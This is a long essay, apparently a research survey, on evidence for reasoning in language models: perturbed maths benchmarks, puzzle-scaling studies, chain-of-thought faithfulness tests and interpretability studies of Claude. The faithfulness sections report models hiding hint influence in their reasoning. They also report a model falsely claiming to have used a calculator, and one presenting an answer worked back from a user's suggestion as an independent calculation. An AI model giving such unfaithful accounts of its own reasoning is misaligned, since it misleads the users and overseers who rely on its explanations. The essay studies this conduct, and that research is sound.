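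| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. They also suspected that the original problems were in the training data, since most models did better on them than on the new versions.

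The results with new names and numbers only weakly support such a broad claim. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.1 points, and Llama 3 8B's rose slightly. The problems with added conditions need more steps, and a person would probably make more mistakes on them too, so they don't test for shortcuts in the same way.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, also questioned the statistics. The score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions, so it depends partly on which questions were included. By a standard formula, a score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 79% to 92%. Gemma 2 9B's 79.1% on the altered problems is just inside that range.

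Ivanova and colleagues found another problem in Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template. The original question was about 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. The new versions therefore had larger numbers, with more digits to add and more to carry. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is not much smaller than the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was less than one point.

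Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of the paper. In their own test, the drops were statistically significant for most models, but that test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. They accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models. Their method accounts for some templates being harder than others and for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The researchers also confirmed that the altered problems contain larger numbers overall. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

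Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to set out their answers in other ways. Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the altered problems when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. Gemma 2B stopped doing significantly worse when it first listed the given quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns.

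A non-significant result doesn't prove that scores held steady, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably. But the study shows that the same fall in score can have different causes. Both teams of critics hold that arithmetic slips are not failures of reasoning. That is plausible under the process account, because a model can choose the right operations for the right reasons and still add wrongly. Frequent slips count against the model under the functional account, which requires reliable answers.

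### Irrelevant clauses

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, into the prompt mostly didn't help.

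One could defend some of these errors by saying that people usually mention things for a reason, so someone who hears that five kiwis were small may suppose that they don't count. This defence doesn't work for a problem that gives the prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay *now*, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off, although the question clearly asks for the current price.

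*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the models' scores fell by no more than two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

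According to the rerun, the models had reasonably decided to use information that might matter. But a language model filtered the problems, and it may have removed exactly those that confuse language models. Most careful readers would see that one of the rejected clauses, "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", is irrelevant. When Opus 4.6 was the judge, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the two judges often disagreed, but the drop was negligible with either selection.

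The rerun therefore shows that clearly irrelevant clauses no longer cause a large drop in these models' accuracy. The models still make many mistakes when a clause is only probably irrelevant. Whether those mistakes count against them depends on how people would answer the same questions. Human judges could also select the clauses better.

### Larger puzzles

A team at Apple that included Mirzadeh then tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Towers of Hanoi and three others:

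- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

A program checked every move. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading reasoning models in early 2025 but are now several generations old.

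On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their token limits. Even when given a complete method for solving the Towers of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of disks.

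DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed on larger puzzles without random sampling, and slightly sooner than with it, so the sampling did not cause the collapse. At temperature zero, the model solved no eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of them and didn't collapse until there were nine disks. In Blocks World, it failed on four-block puzzles at temperature zero but solved 44.1% of them with sampling.

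#### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment was at fault. A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, but the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000 tokens. In someone else's test, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every failure on those puzzles against the models.

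When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models may have reproduced a program from their training data, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is correct, and it invalidates the results for six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

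The objection about output length is weaker. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about eight or nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misestimated their output limits. But with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. Stopping early would not explain mistakes in the moves the models did write.

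In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length was no longer an obstacle, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which also used the Towers of Hanoi, likewise reports that token limits were not the main constraint.

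The outcome was very different with solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, two pairs can cross and one can return repeatedly, so the solution is long but simple. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that puzzles of any size are hard when they have very few possible solutions.

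#### What the collapse means

A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning, because errors compound and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model solves 18.2% of eight-disk towers and its error rate per move stays the same, it should solve about 0.182², or 3%, of nine-disk towers. It would then have about a 43% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. DeepSeek-R1's results at eight and nine disks are therefore roughly what a small, constant error rate would produce.

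A constant error rate can't explain the shorter chains of thought, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing was hard for the models partly because examples of it are rare online. If so, the models' success depended on their training data as well as the rules they were given.

The experiment is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in a single answer, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about a single move. Meyerson and colleagues later solved a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi by giving models one move at a time and taking a vote on each.

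*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, and again reports failures as the puzzles grow.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) shuffled the conditions in logic problems. This lowered reasoning models' scores, even though the order of the conditions doesn't affect what follows from them. Shuffling is a cleaner alteration than adding disks because it changes neither the logic nor the length of the problem. Sensitivity to order is among the clearest failures that researchers still found in reasoning models in 2026. The paper also tested problems in which 50 of the 100 conditions repeated the other 50 with different names. These were about as hard for the models as problems with 100 different conditions, and the chains of thought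 rarely used the repetition.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Most altered problems test whether a model still answers correctly after a change. Researchers can also ask a model which rule it used, as Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "horizontal".

ConceptARC is a simpler version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which was created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Like other successful models, it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

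The researchers gave ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Claude, Gemini and a group of people, and asked for the rule along with the answer. When they produced the right grid, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90% of the time.

The models' other rules were either wrong, or fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini gave a rule based on the sizes of the numbers that stood for the colours. The numbers were arbitrary, and people who saw the colours couldn't have used them.

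A wrong rule counts more against a model than an unintended rule that fits every example. If a wrong rule gives the right grid, it does so by luck. But a solver who finds an unintended rule that fits has still drawn a conclusion from the evidence, and that conclusion isn't unreasonable just because the designer preferred a different rule. In practice, though, a rule about colour codes will probably fail when the codes change.

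The comparison also depends on whether the stated rules reflect how the models found their answers. Melanie Mitchell reports that each model's rule almost always matched the grid the model produced, even when both were wrong. This match makes the rules useful evidence of how the models found their answers, but it doesn't establish that a model followed its rule step by step.

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. The models solved few of the puzzles when the researchers presented them as images. In some cases, the models stated the intended rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged something else, such as the size of the grid.

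### What people would score

A fall in a model's score on altered problems is hard to interpret unless we know how the same changes affect people. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't test any pupils. Children make errors like the one about the kiwis. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36.

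The comparison also depends on which people we choose. Arkoudas thinks testing untrained people's reasoning is like judging human singing by how people sing in the shower, and he would compare models with trained reasoners. That standard is fair for a system that its makers sell as an expert, but too strict for deciding whether a system reasons at all, since most people would fail it on some problems.

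People and models also have to be tested under the same conditions. Few people could write out all 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they had no disks to move, and nobody would conclude from this that they can't reason. But a person who had learned the method would probably notice an illegal move and go back, so a fair experiment should record corrections as well as final scores.

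Human scores can also help to detect contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while human contestants did better. This makes it less likely that the 2025 problems were harder and more likely that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. The comparison is rough, though, because different students took part each year.

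## Evidence from written reasoning steps and internal computation

A right answer to an altered problem is only indirect evidence of how a model found it. On the process account, a model reasons only if its steps depend on the logical relations between their contents. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought that usually reads like an argument, but these written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A model could get its answer in some other way and still write a plausible argument, as a student might copy an answer from the back of the book and then fill in some working. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

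### Changing the steps

Researchers can test whether a step contributes to an answer by changing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a woman who has five apples and buys three more. The model writes that she now has 5 + 3 = 8, and the researchers change this to 5 + 7 = 12. If the model continues with eight apples without mentioning the change, it has bypassed the step. If it writes that she bought three apples, not seven, it has corrected the step. If it continues with 12, the step has affected its answer.

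In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran such tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chains of thought short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

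The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without writing any steps, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so the steps were much more useful in algebra.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the steps with rows of dots, which gave the network extra tokens to process but no useful text. This didn't improve its accuracy. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, so their benefit probably didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording.

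Larger models relied less on their steps in most of these tasks. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the opposite with a task that is very hard to do without steps. The task closely resembles the problem of the rearranged cups. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model has to work out where they are after as many as 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one, then checked whether the model applied the remaining swaps correctly to the wrong arrangement.

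Xin tested 25 open models and always took the most probable token, so random sampling played no part. These are the results, in per cent, for one family of models after their full training:

| Model | Followed the altered step | Right without steps, 2 swaps | Right without steps, 4 or more swaps | Right with steps, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85 | 23 | 5 | 45 |
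| Qwen3 4B | 91 | 46 | 5 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94 | 45 | 5 | 69 |
| Qwen3 14B | over 99 | 58 | 4 | over 99 |

Four letters have 24 possible arrangements, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Without written steps, even the largest model did no better than chance once there were four or more swaps.

The two studies are compatible. A large model can often answer a school science question in a single pass, and in those cases its answer doesn't depend on the steps it writes first. No model in Xin's study could follow four swaps in a single pass, so the models that could do the task had to use their written steps.

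Xin's result is good evidence of reasoning on the process account, because the largest model applied each swap to whatever arrangement was in the text. That model also meets the functional account's reliability requirement, but only on this narrow task. No model corrected the wrong arrangement more than 6% of the time, even though the original problem was still in the prompt, so a critic could object that the models used their notes without checking them. But someone who continues from a copying error in their own notes is still reasoning from what the notes say.

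These tests can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step often has little effect, because long chains of thought are repetitive and the model can recover the information from other steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often restate a deleted idea later. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the deleted step was useless.

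A changed answer can also mislead. If a finished chain of thought states the answer, as in "the answer is 12", a model may copy that number regardless of the earlier steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises this objection to studies that corrupt completed chains. The objection doesn't apply to Xin's experiment, because the models continued from the altered step and had no final answer to copy.

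*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses random sampling to measure how much a sentence influences a model's solution. The researchers had a model write the rest of its solution 100 times from a given point, and compared the answers it reached with and without the sentence. Sentences that organised the solution had more influence than individual calculations. A person solving a problem also depends heavily on the choice of approach, because an arithmetic mistake is easier to fix than a bad plan.

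### Planted hints

Researchers can also test whether a model's chain of thought mentions everything that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

The best-known study of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation could still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that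 led models to exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. When the hint was a suggestion meant to make the model agree with someone, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average.

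These percentages are inexact because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A chain of thought might mention the expert's opinion in passing without presenting it as a reason. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Models can also give misleading accounts of their reasoning when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions, including pairs whose answers should be opposite. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

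This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can omit an important cause of the answer. Whether the model reasoned is a separate question, as research on people illustrates.

### People's mistaken accounts of their own reasons

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord, making it sway. Many of them soon found the solution, but most didn't mention the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of it.

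Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) discusses this experiment and one of their own, in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked whether it had affected their choice said it hadn't.

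Maier's subjects were wrong about where their idea came from, but they had still worked out how to join the cords, which required seeing that a weight would make a cord swing far enough to catch. The shoppers had no difference in quality to reason about, so they probably made up their explanations. People can therefore give a mistaken account of their reasons whether or not they reasoned.

The same is true of a model that follows a hint without mentioning it. The hint may have led it to consider option C, which it then chose for good reasons, or it may have chosen C because of the hint and made up an argument afterwards. Measuring how often models acknowledge hints doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could distinguish them by varying whether the hinted answer is correct and checking whether the model still follows the hint when the evidence is against it.

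The comparison with people is limited because Maier's subjects explained themselves after solving the problem, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, and that text becomes part of its input. A closer human counterpart would be the notes someone makes while working, which can be incomplete and still be essential to the result.

### Meaningless traces

A more radical doubt is that chains of thought may help a model even if their content is irrelevant to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data.

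They used a standard search method called A\*, which explores a maze cell by cell and keeps track of the most promising routes. Each training example contained a maze, a written record of the search (the trace) and the path to the goal. A program could then check whether every step in a network's own traces was legitimate.

For a second set of networks, the researchers swapped the traces at random, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The final paths were still correct. A third set saw only mazes and paths. These are the percentages of new mazes that each kind of network solved after 500,000 training examples:

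| Training examples contained | Mazes of the same type as in training | Mazes with many long corridors | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others, or better. In another experiment, networks trained on a different type of maze had to solve cave-like ones. Those trained on correct traces solved 62.1%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%.

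Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further without making the traces more reliable. On the type of maze used in this second experiment, the accuracy of networks trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of their correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As in DeepSeek's training, the reward did not depend on the quality of the steps.

If a network writes a record of searching the wrong maze and then solves the right one, it can't be getting its path from what the record describes, so the useful computation must happen elsewhere. When a model does better after writing something first, then, the text may not contain the steps of its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning, because accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped traces and recovered when they swapped all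 of them.

A difference in training may explain why irrelevant traces helped when rows of dots had not. These networks had trained on the swapped traces from the start, whereas Lanham and colleagues' model had never learned to use dots. Xin cites work by Pfau and colleagues, who showed that networks can move some of their computation into filler tokens.

The maze networks also had only about 380 million weights, although the results were largely similar when the team trained an existing model with eight billion. The experiment shows that intermediate text can help without being meaningful, but not that it usually helps this way. In Xin's task, the content of each step mattered a great deal, since changing it changed the answer predictably.

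#### Kambhampati's argument

Kambhampati and colleagues, several of whom worked on the maze study, draw a stronger conclusion in their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They want researchers to stop treating chains of thought as evidence of how a model thinks. They say their question is whether the text leads to the solution in any logical way, not whether models reason as people do.

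Kambhampati and colleagues dispute the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1, when the model wrote "aha" as if it had suddenly realised something. They argue that, unlike a person who says "aha", a model has no change of mind to report, because its next pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token in the input.

They also point out that a long chain of thought doesn't show that a model is thinking hard. One of the maze networks often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls, which A\* could solve with very little searching. A convincing chain of thought can also mislead people. In an experiment with people who couldn't check a model's answers, seeing its chain of thought made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

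Kambhampati and colleagues sensibly recommend checking a model's solutions instead of trusting its explanations, particularly when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. But their evidence supports a narrower claim than their title suggests. A chain of thought may be meaningless for one network and task but essential for another, so researchers have to test each case.

*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests treating the text as the network's working memory. On that view, what a token does for the network may differ from what it means to an English reader. The two largely coincided in Xin's experiment but differed completely in the maze experiment.

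### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can also look for steps that a model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

A person working this out would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. The model might instead have memorised a similar sentence. It wrote no intermediate steps, so the researchers had to examine its internal activity.

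This is difficult because most of the units in such a network, called neurons, take part in many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million components called features. Each feature tends to become active for something recognisable, such as Texas or words for capital cities. They traced which features influenced which others, grouped similar ones and drew a diagram of the main connections.

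The diagram showed that the features for Dallas activated the features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these two sets of features made "Austin" a more likely answer.

Because the diagram describes an imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original:

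- When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named the capitals of other states.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital.
- When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The researchers had found the California features by asking the same question about Oakland. In the last test, the prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model gave the answer that would be right if Dallas were in California. This is strong evidence that "Texas" was a step towards "Austin". *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, explains that an internal quantity may merely be correlated with some fact, whereas an intervention like this can show that the output depends on that quantity.

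A defender of a strict process account could reply that the model only chained two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Gottlieb and colleagues would not count the link from "Paris" to "France" as an inference. But the second step took two inputs, the state and the request for a capital, and changing either one changed the answer to match. That is more structure than a simple link between two ideas, and it fits a looser process account, such as Buckner's, quite well. It is weaker evidence that the model applied a formal rule, because the model had probably learned from its training data that Austin is the capital of Texas.

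### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked how the model writes rhyming verse. It might improvise until the end of a line and then look for a word that rhymes, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's "improv artist" would, or it might pick the rhyme first.

The prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line comparing his hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit".

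The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The features for "rabbit" helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. In a further test with 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

So a model can write one token at a time and still choose a later word before the words that lead up to it. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model didn't always plan, or their method missed some of the plans.

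The finding is relevant to the functional account, because many problems require choosing a goal before choosing the steps. It shows less about logical inference, because a rhyme is a good reason to choose "rabbit" in a poem but isn't evidence that anything is true.

### Shortcuts and mistaken explanations

The methods that revealed the step through Texas also revealed a parallel shortcut, in which features for Dallas directly increased the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. When the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, one route depended on features for Jordan, and another promoted sports in general because the prompt contained the word "sport".

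A single answer can therefore come partly from reasoning and partly from association. In the Dallas example, the interventions show that the two-step route was strong enough to change the answer, but they don't show that it was the only influence.

The model's method of addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, it estimated a sum near 92 along one route and computed the last digit, 5, along another, which together gave 95. But when someone asked how it had got the answer, its output described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

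The explanation was wrong, although the sum was right and the internal method was reasonable. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. Some of the features it used for addition were also active in quite different settings, such as working out the year of a journal article from its volume number, so the model probably had not just memorised the sum of 36 and 59.

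Other explanations were more misleading. When the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing. In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5 as part of a longer problem, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

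The division was correct, and changing the user's suggestion changed the result to match. On the process account, the model was drawing a conclusion from the suggested answer but presenting it as a calculation from the original problem. When it needed the square root of 0.64, however, the model computed the root of 64 regardless of the answer the user suggested. The written steps could look equally sound in both cases, and only the interventions revealed the difference.

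None of these experiments tests the agent account, because an intervention can only show that one internal state produces another.

### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their examples aren't representative of the model's behaviour. They estimate that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

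Some of the gaps arise because the imitation network doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The researchers make up the difference with added terms that they can't interpret. The method also takes as given how the model moves information between positions in the text. It can show that the model used the user's suggestion about the cosine, for example, but not why the model paid attention to it.

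The interventions may sometimes exaggerate a feature's usual role, because researchers had to make some features several times more active than normal. In swaps like the one between Texas and California, some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The study therefore establishes that certain multistep processes occur in this model, but not how often they occur. Because the method misses so much, a step it fails to find may still be present.

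### Newer studies

Research in 2026 has begun to compare reasoning models' internal activity with the text they write. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models from 2025. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity, and applied it throughout each chain of thought. They also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning model had settled on an answer.

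On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. When interrupted, the models usually gave that answer too. On harder science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved gradually as the models wrote.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the development of a model's internal answer and that of its written argument, where a score of zero means that the two develop together. R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. So on the harder questions, R1's written argument developed almost together with its internal answer, but GPT-OSS's did so only in part.

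*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. Typically, a model's provisional answers change until a sharp turning point, often confined to a single step. After that, the probability of its answer stays the same. Stopping at this point shortened the chains of thought by as much as 55% with little loss of accuracy.

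Steps that leave an answer unchanged may still be useful. Checking a correct sum doesn't change the total, but the check could have caught a mistake if there had been one. To find out whether a model's later steps are real checks, researchers would need to give it wrong provisional answers and see whether it corrects them.

Boppana and colleagues also found evidence relevant to the dispute about "aha". Sudden realisations and changes of direction in the text occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed large shifts in the predicted answer. This suggests that such phrases aren't merely decorative, although the researchers couldn't consistently show that a phrase and a shift occurred at the same moment.

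Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened more directly. They gave small models lists of facts about invented names, then asked questions that required two to six lookups, similar to asking who teaches Anna's neighbour. The model wrote the result of each lookup. The researchers left this text unchanged but replaced the internal activity behind one result with activity from a run in which that result was a different name.

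If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to the one that follows from the substitute name. Qwen3-4B's answer changed this way 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers made the substitution at a random place in the text. Even altering the original fact in the prompt in the same way produced the expected change only 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much effect as the method could detect.

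Rewriting the step in the visible text changed the answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Studies that only edit the text may therefore overstate how much a model depends on the internal content of its steps. The internal substitution worked much less consistently in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, succeeding 68% of the time when a problem had two lookups but only 30% when it had six.

Since the names were invented, Qwen3-4B couldn't have relied on associations from its training data, as Claude might have done with Texas and Austin. It had to apply the same kind of lookup to whatever name it was given. This is closer to the general rules that a strict process account requires, though the task was simple and the model was small.

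Anthropic has since applied a new method, the Jacobian lens, to Claude. The Decoder reports that the lens revealed a small set of internal patterns with a distinct role, which the company compares to working memory. The lens shows which words these patterns correspond to as the model works, including words that never appear in its output.

The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reports that the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary, so a more complicated idea may show up in pieces or not at all. Anthropic also acknowledges that well-practised behaviour can bypass the patterns the lens reveals. A word that the lens picks up counts as a step in the model's reasoning only if changing it changes the answer, as replacing Texas with California did.

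## Evidence from proofs that did not exist before

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. These proofs are unusual evidence about reasoning because a model can't have copied a finished proof that nobody had written. A program has also verified every step of several of the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company that trained it to know that those proofs are correct.

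A new proof may still use mathematics that was in the training data. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls suggesting in May that an early AI result was a lucky case, partly because "the needed math was known". He has since dropped that objection because he suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics.

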